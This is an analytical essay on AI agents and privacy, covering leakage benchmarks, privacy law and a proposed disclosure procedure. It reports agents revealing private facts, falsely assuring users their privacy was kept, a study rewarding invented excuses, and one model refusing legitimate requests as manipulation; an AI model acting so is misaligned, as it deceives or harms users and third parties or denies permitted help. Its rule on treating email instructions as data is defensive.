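| Claude Opus 5 | OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Claude Opus 5 leaked information 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so developers need to test the whole product, not just the model.

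None of these percentages estimates how often agents leak in ordinary use. Guo and colleagues rewrote requests to make over-disclosure more tempting, and kept only tasks on which an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol had leaked. In one task, a recruiter wants to update a manager on job candidates, and the rewritten request asks for the original wording of "any candidate-specific context that affects where someone stands". GPT-6 Astra told the manager that an applicant had disclosed a misdemeanour from 2017. A human assistant might well have made the same mistake. Goel and Gurevych also selected scenarios on which other models had failed, and treat their rates as a ranking. Opus 5's higher percentage does not show that it is less discreet than Opus 4.7, because the two models took different tests.

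The legal tests are useful for sorting these failures, because an agent that writes to the wrong person needs a different remedy from one that tells the right person too much.

### The wrong recipient

An agent that gives information to someone with no right to it fails the reasonable expectations test. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, studied this with simulated conversations in which one AI character holds a home address, a bank account number or a national identity number and another tries to get it. They varied whether anyone really needed the information and whether the character asking was the right one to receive it, and gave some holders trusting or sceptical personalities. The table shows how many of 27 conversations ended in disclosure when Gemini 2.5 Flash played both parts.

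| Situation | Should the holder share? | No added personality | Trusting | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the information | No | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| The asker's job involves such information, but not in this conversation | No | 2 | 24 | 3 |
| Someone needs the information, but not the asker | No | 16 | 17 | 12 |
| The asker needs the information and may have it | Yes | 27 | 27 | 22 |

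Holders without an added personality had the most trouble with the third situation. In one example, a student is owed a refund and the billing office needs her bank details, but a fellow student asks for them. The request seems reasonable because the office does need the details. Three other models also gave the information to the wrong person in 12 to 18 of 27 conversations.

The client in the Thursday example could benefit from the same confusion. The meeting has to move, so asking which hospital the user is visiting can sound like part of rescheduling it. However, the models here were playing people guarding their own secrets, not agents working for a user. The samples are also small (each set of 27 is nine scenarios run three times), and most of the models are old.

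Even when nobody is trying to trick them, models differ widely in how well they account for who will receive a message. In Goel and Gurevych's test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 each leaked in 12.5% of the scenarios that depended on the recipient, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 45.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all of them. Opus 4.7 leaked more often, in 33.3% of scenarios, when a forbidden item was right next to one that the task needed, although there were only 18 such scenarios.

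### More than the task needs

Agents appear to breach the limit on amount most often, by sending the right person too much. In *PrivacyFlow*, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich examined 200 leaks by an agent running Gemini 3.8 Flash. In half, the agent chose more revealing content than the task required, such as a full street address when the recipient only wanted to confirm a postcode. In another 31%, it misjudged how sensitive something was or who had authorised its release. For example, it treated a customs broker's broad request for technical specifications as permission to send a secret formula.

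Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models can usually tell which area of someone's life is relevant, but not which details within that area to withhold. When GPT-5 wrote to a university's financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the financial facts the office needed but also revealed 14.3% of those the office had no reason to know.

Agents are more careful with information that is obviously sensitive. In AgentCIScope, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details on average, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. They also broke the GDPR's general rules more often than its special protection for categories such as health. Agents therefore seem to follow something like the law's list of sensitive information. That list leaves out the custody hearing, so they may treat it as an ordinary scheduling detail.

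Agents also disclose too much when they explain themselves. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiated over tasks for employees, one of whom had said privately that she didn't want to be paired with a certain colleague. Despite instructions not to disclose personal information, 41 of 135 agents revealed her objection, usually as the reason for turning down a task. Only five gave the details behind it. A coworker had asked what the real obstacle was and listed "a colleague" among the possible answers, which many agents took as permission to name that category.

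*AgentTell* (2026) found that an agent can expose private facts about the user through the options it clicks on a website, even when its instructions stress privacy. Someone who read only the agent's messages would miss these disclosures, and the agents often wrongly assured users that their privacy was protected. The researchers tested the agents on simple websites they had built themselves, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

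### What to say when someone asks why

Xiao and colleagues tested what an agent should write when it has to protect a secret but the other person expects an explanation. They ran 792 scenarios with seven models and had a simulated recipient ask two natural follow-up questions. Another model then tried to guess the secret, scoring 1 for an exact guess and 0.5 for the right category. The combined score in the table is $(1 - \text{leakage}) \times \text{usefulness}$. All figures are averages over the models.

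| What the agent does | Leakage | Usefulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with no privacy instruction | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Avoids the subject | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Gives a true but vaguer reason | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gives a false reason | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The false reason gets the best combined score. For the user who wants time off for a job interview, the agent would tell the supervisor that the user has a training session. Xiao and colleagues deny that this is deception. They argue that the supervisor only needs to plan cover, and they compare the false reason to telling a manager about "a personal appointment" instead of therapy. But a therapy session is a personal appointment, so their comparison supports the vaguer reason, not the false one.

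They would also limit false reasons to facts about the user, but one of their examples breaks this limit. Someone asks their partner about a colleague's disciplinary case, and the agent replies that the partner has mixed up the names and blames an invented employee. A user who asks an agent to move meetings hasn't authorised it to lie, and will have to keep up the story afterwards.

The leakage column is more useful than the combined score for a developer who rules out lying. With every model, agents leaked least when they avoided the subject, which supports sending the client only a new time. The test probably makes avoidance look clumsier than it is, because the instructions prohibited phrases such as "I'd rather keep that private". In one conversation the agent answered a direct question by talking about coffee machines, when a polite refusal might have satisfied the recipient better.

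Vaguer reasons also leaked less than unprotected answers, but they protected secrets poorly after follow-up questions. The share of secrets the guesser got exactly right rose by 11.8 percentage points after those questions, compared with 8.3 when the agent avoided the subject. An agent that mentions "a commitment that can't move" therefore needs to know how to respond when the client asks what the commitment is.

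### Facts kept for later

An agent with long-term memory can easily use information for a purpose unrelated to the original one. Mireshghallah and colleagues invented ten people with about 147 remembered facts each, and had eight models write messages for them on about 46 occasions. A typical message needed seven of the facts, while 84 would have been inappropriate to include.

Some of the resulting disclosures had no connection to the task. One message to a landlord about a lease mentioned that the tenant's nursing licence had been suspended. Another gave a company's human resources department the case number of an employee's divorce.

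Such mistakes add up over more tasks and repeated runs. The researchers counted a fact as violated if a model ever revealed it where it didn't belong. For GPT-5, the share of violated facts rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when they ran every task five times, because the model revealed different facts each time. A model with probability $p$ of revealing a fact in one attempt has probability $1-(1-p)^n$ of revealing it at least once in $n$ attempts. If $p$ is 5%, the probability is 23% after five attempts.

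The other models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from 14.8% (GPT-4o) to 69.1% (Qwen-3 32B). *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the labels are missing from the published data, so other researchers may struggle to repeat the work.

Storing more irrelevant facts made GPT-5 reveal more of them without improving its messages. This is a practical reason, besides the legal one, for an agent not to keep a note of the diagnosis after moving Thursday's meetings. Further training can make the problem worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model trained to be more helpful may start volunteering remembered details, for example by mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

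These tests only catch facts that appear in a message, so an agent could use the diagnosis to rank insurance policies and still pass.

### Planning before acting

Simply telling an agent to protect privacy doesn't reliably work. When the researchers in *PrivacyFlow* added such an instruction, the share of tasks completed without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points, and for one model it fell. They had more success by making the agent plan what it would disclose:

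1. It rates how sensitive the information is and looks for anything moving from one setting into another.
2. It plans its steps and notes, for each piece of information, whom it is about, who created it and why, and what each recipient already knows.
3. It predicts what recipients could work out from what they receive. For example, a meeting agenda that mentioned "remediation actions" gave away a confidential audit to the manager under review.
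4. It checks each disclosure against the information's original purpose and, for other people's information, whether anyone authorised it.
5. It decides to go ahead, stop or ask the user. It can also revise the plan by leaving details out or making them less precise.

A separate agent then carries out the plan. Steps 2 and 4 cover much the same questions as the related purpose test. Step 3 adds that harmless details can be revealing in combination, which the legal tests leave implicit.

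The researchers tried this on 986 sequences of about six tasks each. New emails and calendar entries arrived between tasks, and the agent couldn't see the lists of who was allowed to know what.

| Model | Sequences without a leak, ordinary agent | With planning | Average task score, ordinary agent | With planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% | 81.7% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% | 75.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
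| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% | 68.8% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 75.3% | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 58.8% | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% | 69.8% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

The ordinary agents were better at single tasks than these figures suggest. Gemini 3.8 Flash leaked nothing in 89.5% of tasks. At that rate, its chance of getting through six in a row without a leak is about 51%, close to the 52.9% the researchers observed. The model took almost four times as long with planning.

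A well-chosen instruction may achieve some of the same benefit more easily. Goel and Gurevych told three models to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing anything. Leakage in the tasks the models attempted fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks they finished rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. This instruction probably worked better than a general reminder about privacy because it specifies what the agent should think about. The scenarios were also simpler, with one message to write instead of six linked tasks.

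### Withholding too much

Mireshghallah and colleagues found that models left out about half of the facts their messages needed. GPT-4o revealed the fewest inappropriate facts but included the smallest share of the necessary ones (43.9%). Stricter privacy instructions made GPT-5 reveal fewer facts of both kinds.

Crude safeguards make agents especially likely to fail at their tasks. Goel and Gurevych had a separate model, which wasn't told the task, delete private details from each draft. Leakage fell from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of tasks finished fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the filter removed information the recipient needed.

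General suspicion doesn't work well either. The sceptical characters in Ebead and colleagues' conversations still gave information to the wrong person 12 times out of 27, and refused five of the 27 people who were entitled to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to take part in the simulation. It described even a university's legitimate request for a student's bank details, which the university needed to pay a stipend, as an attempt at manipulation.

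Some failures that look like excessive caution are ordinary mistakes. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, planning prevented 382 leaks but caused 57 new leaks and 240 new task failures. In 201 of those failures, neither the ordinary agent nor the planning agent had leaked anything, so the user lost help without gaining any privacy. The planning agent had usually sent something, but with details missing or wrong.

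Whether an agent is too cautious also depends on the user, so *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) scores over-sharing and needless refusal against each user's policy.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Most of these tests do not reward an agent for checking with its user. Mireshghallah and colleagues told models to output only the finished message, and AgentCIBench counts a reply that deflects the task as a refusal. An agent that sensibly asked whether to tell the manager about Thursday's appointment would score badly.

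The planning agent in *PrivacyFlow* could ask the user questions, and how often it did varied greatly. The table shows the share of sequences in which the agent leaked nothing and earned at least half of the available task score. The last column also counts as successes the questions that the user approved.

| Model | Tasks in which it asked | Successful sequences | Counting approved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
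| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.1% | 75.1% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.3% | 67.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 69.9% | 98.2% |

GPT-5.4 got its near-perfect result by asking the user about almost everything. The "user" was another AI model that readily approved most plans, so the last column doesn't show how many of these disclosures real people would accept.

A better test would use real users, reward an agent for asking about the clinic, and penalize it for asking whether it may propose Monday. It would also need to show the message to people in the colleague's position, since their expectations are the ones that would matter under the law.

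## When the user, the provider and third parties expect different things

Once an agent can read the colleague's email about the custody hearing, three parties have expectations about how the email will be used. The colleague wrote only to the user, as a friend, and expects the user to be discreet. The user connected the mailbox to get things done and expects the agent to use whatever helps. The provider runs the agent as a business and may hope to train models on the messages it handles or to sell advertising. The reasonable expectations test can't settle a conflict between them until someone decides which party's position the reasonable person should be imagined in.

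### What the provider may do for its own benefit

The provider has the weakest claim, because neither the user nor the colleague shared anything for its benefit. In its statement of 4 December 2026, the Irish Data Protection Commission warned that connecting an agent to email or direct messages gives it access to private information "on an unprecedented scale". Several companies committed not to train AI models on private messages after the regulator told them that such training seriously intrudes on users and non-users and doesn't comply with the GDPR. The regulator mentioned no exception for users who agree, which makes sense because a user can't agree on behalf of everyone who has written to them.

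These commitments have gaps. Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* says they apply in Europe and that the regulator didn't name the companies, so users can't check whether their provider is among them. The commitments cover private communications, but the clinic appointment is in a calendar, so its protection depends on the GDPR's rules for special category data, which includes health data. The regulator was less absolute about this data, saying that companies may not train on it "unless in full compliance with the GDPR".

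It is also unclear whether an agent's note summarising the colleague's email still counts as a private communication. The note should count as one, since otherwise a provider could avoid its commitment by having the agent take notes.

The regulator reminded people that they can opt out of AI training. That helps users, who can change the settings of their account with the provider. The colleague has no account and probably doesn't know there is anything to opt out of, so a ban protects third parties better than an opt-out does.

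The Irish statement covers only model training. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published by the UK's regulator, the ICO, on 13 November, examines advertising, including emerging uses such as agents that act for consumers. Its central finding is that AI agents don't create new data protection requirements for online advertising. Organisations remain responsible for what their systems do with personal information, and people's choices must still shape how organisations use it.

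The ICO warns that advertising systems may combine conversations, behaviour and other signals to infer information that a person never provided and "wouldn't reasonably expect the system to infer". It also wants people to be able to recognise advertising and understand how their prompts and earlier interactions affect what they see.

Suppose a provider earns commission from one travel insurer, and its agent uses the clinic appointment in the user's calendar to decide which policy to show first. The user asked for a comparison and would assume the result was ordinary help. The user would learn about the commission from an "advertisement" label, but not that the agent had used a calendar entry to rank the policies. A human agent's duty not to profit from a principal's confidential information would rule this out, and a provider should accept the same limit.

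### Whose expectations the law protects

Even if the provider's own uses are set aside, the user and the colleague may disagree. Privacy statutes generally favor the data subject, here the colleague. In California, the "consumers" whose expectations count include all state residents, even those who have bought nothing, so a colleague there is a consumer in relation to an AI company they have never heard of. California's statute also classifies the contents of email as sensitive unless the business is the intended recipient, and the colleague intended the email for the user.

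However, these laws mainly regulate organisations. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts an individual who processes personal data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Without an exemption like this, anyone with an address book would need a legal ground for every entry.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this exemption narrowly in two cases under an earlier law with nearly the same wording. Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer in a Swedish parish, used her home computer to make web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She described their jobs and hobbies, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court held that the exemption doesn't cover publishing information on the internet for an indefinite number of people. It also held that the remark about the foot was health data, which is subject to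 stricter rules.

František Ryneš put a camera under the eaves of his family's house in the Czech Republic after attackers had broken its windows several times. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite. The recordings helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming. In *Ryneš* (2014), the Court held that filming even part of a public space was not a purely personal activity, but that the law could still take account of Ryneš's interest in protecting his home and family. A person who loses the exemption for personal activities has to justify what they did, and Ryneš may well have been able to do so.

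The Court also observed in *Ryneš* that writing letters and keeping an address book are personal activities even when they touch on other people's private lives. This suggests that a user who has an agent sort private mail is usually exempt. Neither case settles whether the exemption still applies when the agent copies the mail to a company's servers.

Section 16 of Australia's Privacy Act similarly exempts information from the country's privacy principles if an individual collects, holds, uses or discloses it only for, or in connection with, their personal, family or household affairs. Since June 2025 Australians have been able to sue individuals for serious invasions of privacy, but only if the invasion was intentional or reckless, so a careless line in a scheduling email would seldom qualify.

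The table shows roughly where this leaves a mailbox that contains other people's information.

| | The user acts for private reasons | The user acts for work | The provider uses the mailbox for its own purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Exempt, unless the activity reaches beyond private life | The GDPR applies, usually to the employer | The GDPR applies |
| Australia | Exempt from the privacy principles | The principles apply to the employer, though most small businesses are exempt | The principles apply, with the same exemption |
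| California | Outside the statute | The statute applies if the employer is large enough or handles enough personal information | The statute applies on the same conditions |

The Thursday example involves a client and a manager, so it belongs in the middle column. Recital 18 of the GDPR limits the exemption to activities with "no connection to a professional or commercial activity". If the user had been rearranging a dinner, telling the guests about the custody hearing would probably have been outside the GDPR, although the colleague would have been just as upset. An agent that protected information only where the GDPR required it would keep the colleague's secret at work but could reveal it at dinner, so developers would do better to use the same standard in both settings.

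Recital 18 also states that the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for household processing, so a user's exemption doesn't extend to the provider. But the provider may argue that it only carries out the user's instructions. Under European law, such a company is a processor and has fewer duties than the controller whose instructions it follows. This argument is reasonable when the user tells the agent exactly what to send, but much weaker when the agent itself decides to mention the hearing, because the provider built the system that made that choice.

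### What regulators ask of organisations that use agents

Both the UK and Hong Kong regulators place responsibility for an agent on the organisation behind it. In its January 2026 report, the ICO explains that suppliers can't leave users to govern an agent because members of the public are unlikely to know how to apply or update the necessary rules without help, or to deal with problems when an agent works too fast for them to follow. The ICO also warns against broadly defined purposes and notes that personal assistants may need information about people the user interacts with.

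The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when an organisation uses people's information without their knowledge. An organisation that gets someone's information from another source must normally tell them within a reasonable period. A provider that followed this literally might have to write to everyone in the user's mailbox, and the colleague would receive a notice from an AI company about an email to a friend. The GDPR makes an exception where giving notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but the organisation must then protect people's interests in other ways. A provider that relies on this exception therefore has good reason to limit what its agent does with correspondents' information.

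The ICO's *Next steps* describes the January report as early-stage thinking that organisations should not read as guidance. The regulator set out its current reading of the law in October, when it asked companies for evidence on how they handle agents. The October document isn't binding either, as Rijo (2026) explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, but the answers will inform a statutory code that the ICO takes into account when it enforces the law. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, as saying that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

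Rijo (2026), *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, counts 30 requests on six themes in the ICO's call for evidence. Only three concern fairness and purpose limitation, including a request for real examples of how organisations judged whether a new purpose was compatible with the old one. Eight concern transparency, where the ICO wants to see summaries and audit trails that show what an agent did and with whose data.

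A summary of that kind could read, "I read nine emails from three people and told the group about your colleague's custody hearing." The user would at least find out about the disclosure and could apologise. The colleague would still depend on the user to tell them, and the group would already know about the hearing.

In Hong Kong, the PCPD recommends that organisations define the purposes for which an agent may process personal data and the circumstances that require human oversight. When an agent's decisions may significantly affect people, the PCPD says a person should keep final control over high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, for example by approving the transmission of personal data to third parties.

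The PCPD is unusual in also addressing individual users, to whom five of its nine recommendations apply. They should avoid collecting too much data, keep it accurate, limit how long they hold it, keep it secure and, under DPP 3, not use it for a new purpose without the data subject's consent. The recommendation on transparency is not among the five, so even if a user followed them all, a friend might never learn that an agent had read their information. Hong Kong law also exempts data that individuals hold only to manage their personal, family or household affairs, so for many private users these recommendations may be good practice rather than legal duties.

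### Harm from combining facts

An agent can also do harm without sending any message that looks wrong. Suppose it tells the client that the user is busy every third Thursday until June. It tells a supplier that the user could meet near the hospital at four on one of those days, and tells a designer that the following Fridays are difficult. Each recipient gets only what they need to arrange a meeting. If the three work on the same project and share what they were told, they may conclude that the user is having chemotherapy.

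In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call this kind of harm compositional and define it by three conditions. Each step must be lawful in itself. Each step must also be necessary for the information to have reached the point where it caused harm. The whole chain must carry information out of the setting in which someone shared it, in breach of that setting's norms or a legal rule that protects the information, and with a real effect on the person.

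Their main example closely resembles action 6. A cancer survivor lives in a country where the law lets people withhold a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor switches on a chatbot's memory and tells it about a fear that the cancer will return. Later, the survivor asks it for help with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft answers never mention cancer, but they refer to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits them, and the insurer's software rates the survivor as a higher risk.

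Separate reviews could easily miss this. The chatbot's operator would check that its memory store was secure, while the insurer would check that its software treated the answers accurately and without bias. The two companies never exchanged data. If the survivor contested the decision, the insurer could point to answers the survivor had submitted.

The claim that every step was lawful is open to challenge. KC and colleagues acknowledge the objection that using the remembered conversation already breached purpose limitation, but reply that the operator's stated purpose, "personalised assistance", covers the use. However, if the purpose depends on what the person was doing when they shared the information, which here was seeking support, then completing an insurance form is a different purpose. The second step would then fail the related purpose test, and no new category of harm would be needed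 to identify the problem.

That solution doesn't work for the three scheduling messages, because they all serve the purpose the user shared the information for. The agent would have to consider what the recipients could work out together, as the planning agent in *PrivacyFlow* tried to do. It could consider its own earlier messages and what it found in the mailbox, but not gossip it never saw.

Because the harm requires every step, an agent can prevent it by refusing just one. KC and colleagues suggest that systems store the context in which someone provided information and restrict its use in other contexts, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant to the topic. In their example, the chatbot could not then have used the hospital visits. Their argument is legal and includes no experiments, and they leave open which combinations cause the most serious harm in practice.

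### Whether the user should always come first

There is a serious case for having the agent simply do what the user wants, which would remove some of these conflicts. People have always been free to reread their letters and act on what they learned, and the household exemptions largely preserve that freedom. An agent that refused to repeat something the user could type in ten seconds would annoy the user without protecting anyone for long.

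The user also knows more than the agent. For example, the colleague may have told the user over lunch that everyone could know about the hearing. And some people have no good claim to have their messages kept private. If a user asks an agent to collect threatening messages from a former partner and send them to the police, the sender would object. A rule that let correspondents veto disclosure would protect the sender at the user's expense.

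One argument for limits is that the user may owe the colleague a duty of confidence. Another is that agents remove the effort that used to limit disclosures. Few people would search ten years of mail for everything an old friend had said about her mental health, but an agent can do it in seconds, and the friend has no way of finding out.

Users also have a selfish reason to want limits on their own agents. Someone with 200 contacts controls one mailbox but may appear in 200 others. If every agent put its user first without exception, that person would fully control one agent but depend on the discretion of 200 other people. Most people would probably accept some restrictions on their own agent in return for the same restrictions on everyone else's. This argument is weaker for people who seldom confide anything by email, because they would get little in return.

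A middle rule would distinguish what the agent decides for itself from what the user specifically orders. When the user has said nothing about the custody hearing, the agent should follow the colleague's reasonable expectations and leave it out. A general instruction such as "do whatever it takes" shouldn't change this, because the user may not have thought of the colleague. If the user tells the agent to mention the hearing, the agent can ask whether the colleague is happy for the others to know. It should normally accept the answer, since the user is in a better position to know and is responsible for the consequences.

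The agent should still refuse an order that would clearly betray someone and do them serious harm, such as an order to send the old friend's mental health history to her employer. It need not refuse to send the former partner's threats to the police on these grounds, even though both tasks involve searching one person's messages and passing them to an authority. The former partner's own conduct gave the police a reason to see the messages, while the friend did nothing that gave her employer a claim to hers.

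A user can get around this rule by lying about having the colleague's permission, or by copying the text and sending it without the agent. The words "clearly" and "serious" also leave room for the kind of disagreement that divided judges and survey participants. But in the Thursday example the user never asked the agent to mention the custody hearing, so a good default would protect the colleague without the agent having to refuse anything.

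The middle rule gives the provider no extra rights. Even if a user may decide to tell the other participants about the hearing, the user can't permit the provider to train on the colleague's email, because the provider isn't the colleague's friend and has no task that requires training on it.

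## The tests written out as a decision procedure

The seven steps below turn the tests into a procedure that a developer could build, taking an agent from a request to a message within these limits. They combine the privacy tests, the rules for human agents and the research on AI agents. The procedure is new, and no court, regulator or company has adopted it.

The procedure applies to one use of one piece of information at a time. A whole email is too large a unit, because one reply to the client might contain both a harmless new date and a reason for the change that could do harm.

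| Step | What the agent consults | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the purpose as narrowly as the request supports | The user's request and, for information from someone else, why that person shared it | One sentence for each purpose |
| 2. Apply any explicit limit | Fixed prohibitions, the user's instructions, requests for confidence | Forbidden, ordered or neither |
| 3. Decide whether the use is related to the purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive | The purposes from step 1 and the kind of information | Yes, no or unclear |
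| 4. Decide whether the user would expect the use, and whether any other data subject would | What each person has written or done and, failing that, what most people would accept | Yes, no or unclear for each person |
| 5. Cut to the minimum | The planned message, search or note | Keep, shorten or drop |
| 6. Act, ask or refrain | The answers so far | One of the three |
| 7. Record the reason | The decision and its sources | A short log entry |

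"Sensitive" here includes anything that could humiliate someone, so it covers the custody hearing as well as the clinic appointment. It also covers the agent's guesses about such matters.

At step 6, the agent refrains if step 2 forbids the use or step 5 removes it. It acts if every answer at steps 3 and 4 is yes. If another data subject wouldn't or might not expect the use, the agent refrains, because the user can't answer for that person. Any remaining doubts concern the user's own information, and the agent asks the user about them if the use could help enough to justify an interruption. Otherwise, it refrains.

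A specific order from the user replaces steps 3 and 4 for the user's own information. For other people's information, the agent first asks whether the person concerned is happy with the disclosure, and it still refuses to betray anyone in a way that would seriously harm them.

### The results for the Thursday example

Action 6 takes up three rows because it combines three different uses.

| Action | Related? | Expected? | Minimum | Result |
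|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offer new times | Yes | Yes | The times | Act |
| 2. Search old email for availability | Yes | Yes, for messages about dates | Recent messages from Thursday's participants | Act, and search further only if that fails |
| 3. Tell the client about the clinic | Arguably | Not by the user | No reason at all | Refrain |
| 4. Tell the manager about the clinic | Arguably | Depends on what the user has told the manager | Usually no reason | Refrain, with two exceptions described below |
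| 5. Mention the custody hearing | Doubtful | Not by the colleague | Proposed times that leave out Friday | Refrain |
| 6. Keep a note of the diagnosis | No | No | No note | Refrain |
| 6. Use the diagnosis to choose a policy | Not directly | Unclear | The user's answer to a question about health | Ask |
| 6. Tell an insurer | Only once the user applies | Unclear | Answers to the insurer's questions | Ask about each answer |

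In action 5, the agent doesn't even need to say that Friday is bad for the colleague. It can propose Monday and Tuesday, and if someone else suggests Friday, the colleague can decline. Webber's *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI* gives similar advice to companies, which can often send an outside service a yes or no instead of the record behind it.

### Whose words count as evidence

Steps 2 and 4 rely partly on the mailbox, and other people wrote most of what is in it. Text in the delegated information is evidence only of what its author wants. For example, a client's claim that the office has already mentioned the hospital is not evidence of what the user wants.

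Askell and colleagues tell Claude to treat instructions inside an email as information, not as commands. The authorship rule has to cover more than instructions, because the client's message contains none. It only implies, perhaps falsely, that the user has already disclosed something.

The same rule lets people relax the limits on their own information. If the colleague had written that everyone could know about the hearing, the agent could rely on that, provided the message really came from the colleague.

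A request for more discretion is safer to follow than a request for less. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction for instructions whose author Claude can't verify. But an agent should never agree to hide something from its own user, because a fraudster would also ask for secrecy.

The user's sent mail needs care too, because the agent may have written some of it. If the agent once told the manager about the clinic by mistake, that message would later look like proof that the user had chosen to tell the manager. The mail program should therefore label everything the agent writes, and the agent shouldn't count those messages as evidence of what the user chose to share.

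### What to tell the manager

The manager already knows about the illness. What the agent needs to know is whether the user wants the manager to hear more, and the mailbox might contain any of the following:

| What the agent finds | What it sends |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the illness | The new time |
| A message from the manager asking how treatment is going | The new time |
| One message in which the user told the manager about the diagnosis | The new time, after asking the user if the manager needs a reason |
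| A message in which the user promised to tell the manager about each treatment day | The new time, and that Thursday is one of the days they discussed |
| A later message in which the user asked not to discuss the illness at work | The new time |

The message in the second row shows that the manager has heard something, but possibly not from the user. The case for sharing is stronger in the third row because the user chose to tell the manager, but disclosing a diagnosis once doesn't mean agreeing to a report on every appointment.

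If the manager needs a reason, for example to decide whether to find a stand-in for the next two months, the agent should ask the user before giving one. California's rules on consent are a good model for how to ask. The California Privacy Protection Agency doesn't accept silence as consent, and it considers a choice between "Yes" and "Ask me later" unfair because there is no way to decline. The agent could ask, "Should I tell your manager that Thursday is a clinic appointment?", offer "Tell" and "Don't tell" as equally easy answers, and send only the new time if the user doesn't reply.

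Only the promise in the fourth row lets the agent give a reason without asking. Even then, "one of the days we discussed" is enough. The manager will understand the phrase, and an assistant who reads the manager's mail will learn very little from it. Before giving this reason, the agent should check that Thursday fits the pattern the user described, because the appointment could be for something else.

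This approach will sometimes be too cautious. The user may have already told the manager everything and be happy for the agent to mention the clinic. But nobody can take back a disclosure. If the agent leaves out the clinic, the manager still gets the new time, and the user can add the reason in one line.

### Choosing a policy and telling an insurer

The request for an insurance comparison comes weeks later and has its own purpose, so the agent starts again at step 1. Deleting its notes doesn't solve the problem, because the clinic appointment is still in the calendar.

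If the agent uses the appointment to rank policies, no outsider learns anything, and the user might get a better policy. But this use isn't directly related to the reason for the calendar entry. The user would also struggle to spot a wrong guess about the illness, since a list of policies doesn't show why one came first.

Ignoring the user's health could be worse than using it, though. Someone with cancer might buy a policy that excludes cancer and find out only when they need treatment abroad. Preventing that is easily worth the interruption, so the agent should ask, "Do you have any medical conditions the policy needs to cover?" The question doesn't reveal the agent's guess to anyone looking over the user's shoulder, and it lets the user correct the guess without having to discuss it.

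Once the user answers, the agent can use the information freely to compare policies, because the user gave it for that purpose. But typing the diagnosis into a comparison website discloses it to the website, so the agent should first download the policies' terms and compare them itself. If a website won't give a quote without medical details, the agent should tell the user and let the user decide.

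An application to an insurer has more serious consequences. A wrong answer could raise the price or leave the user without cover, and a diagnosis in an insurer's files is hard to remove. In some countries, the law also allows people to withhold a past diagnosis. The agent should show the user each health question with a proposed answer, based only on what the user has said about their health and never on the calendar. It shouldn't volunteer anything the form doesn't ask for or enter an answer it knows is false.

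If a user asks for a comparison and the agent moves on to the application form because that seems the natural next step, the agent is using the user's answer for something the user hasn't requested.

### Rules and standards

Legal scholars distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50, from standards, such as a duty to drive reasonably. The difference, according to Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), is that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard requires after someone has acted. Rules usually take more effort to create, and standards usually take more effort to interpret, both for people deciding what to do and for the courts that judge them.

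The reasonable expectations test is a standard, which causes two problems for an agent. The agent has to decide before it sends a message, and for nearly all messages no court will ever decide whether the agent was right. In practice, the provider decides what the standard requires when it trains the agent, whether or not it writes this down.

Agents also make the same decision many times. Suppose settling a question in advance with a rule costs an extra $F$, and interpreting the standard afresh costs an extra $d$ each time. The rule is cheaper once the number of decisions exceeds $F/d$. With invented figures, a provider might spend \$100,000 on finding out whether people accept health reasons in scheduling emails, and save one cent per message in computing and mistakes. The rule would pay for itself after ten million messages, which takes ten weeks if a million users each move one meeting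 a week.

A rule can be detailed. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as separate from when the law gets its content, so "Never mention health" and the five-row table about the manager are both rules in his sense. Few office workers would consult such a table before each email, but an agent can do so with almost no effort. Developers can therefore write more detailed rules for agents than lawmakers can sensibly write for people.

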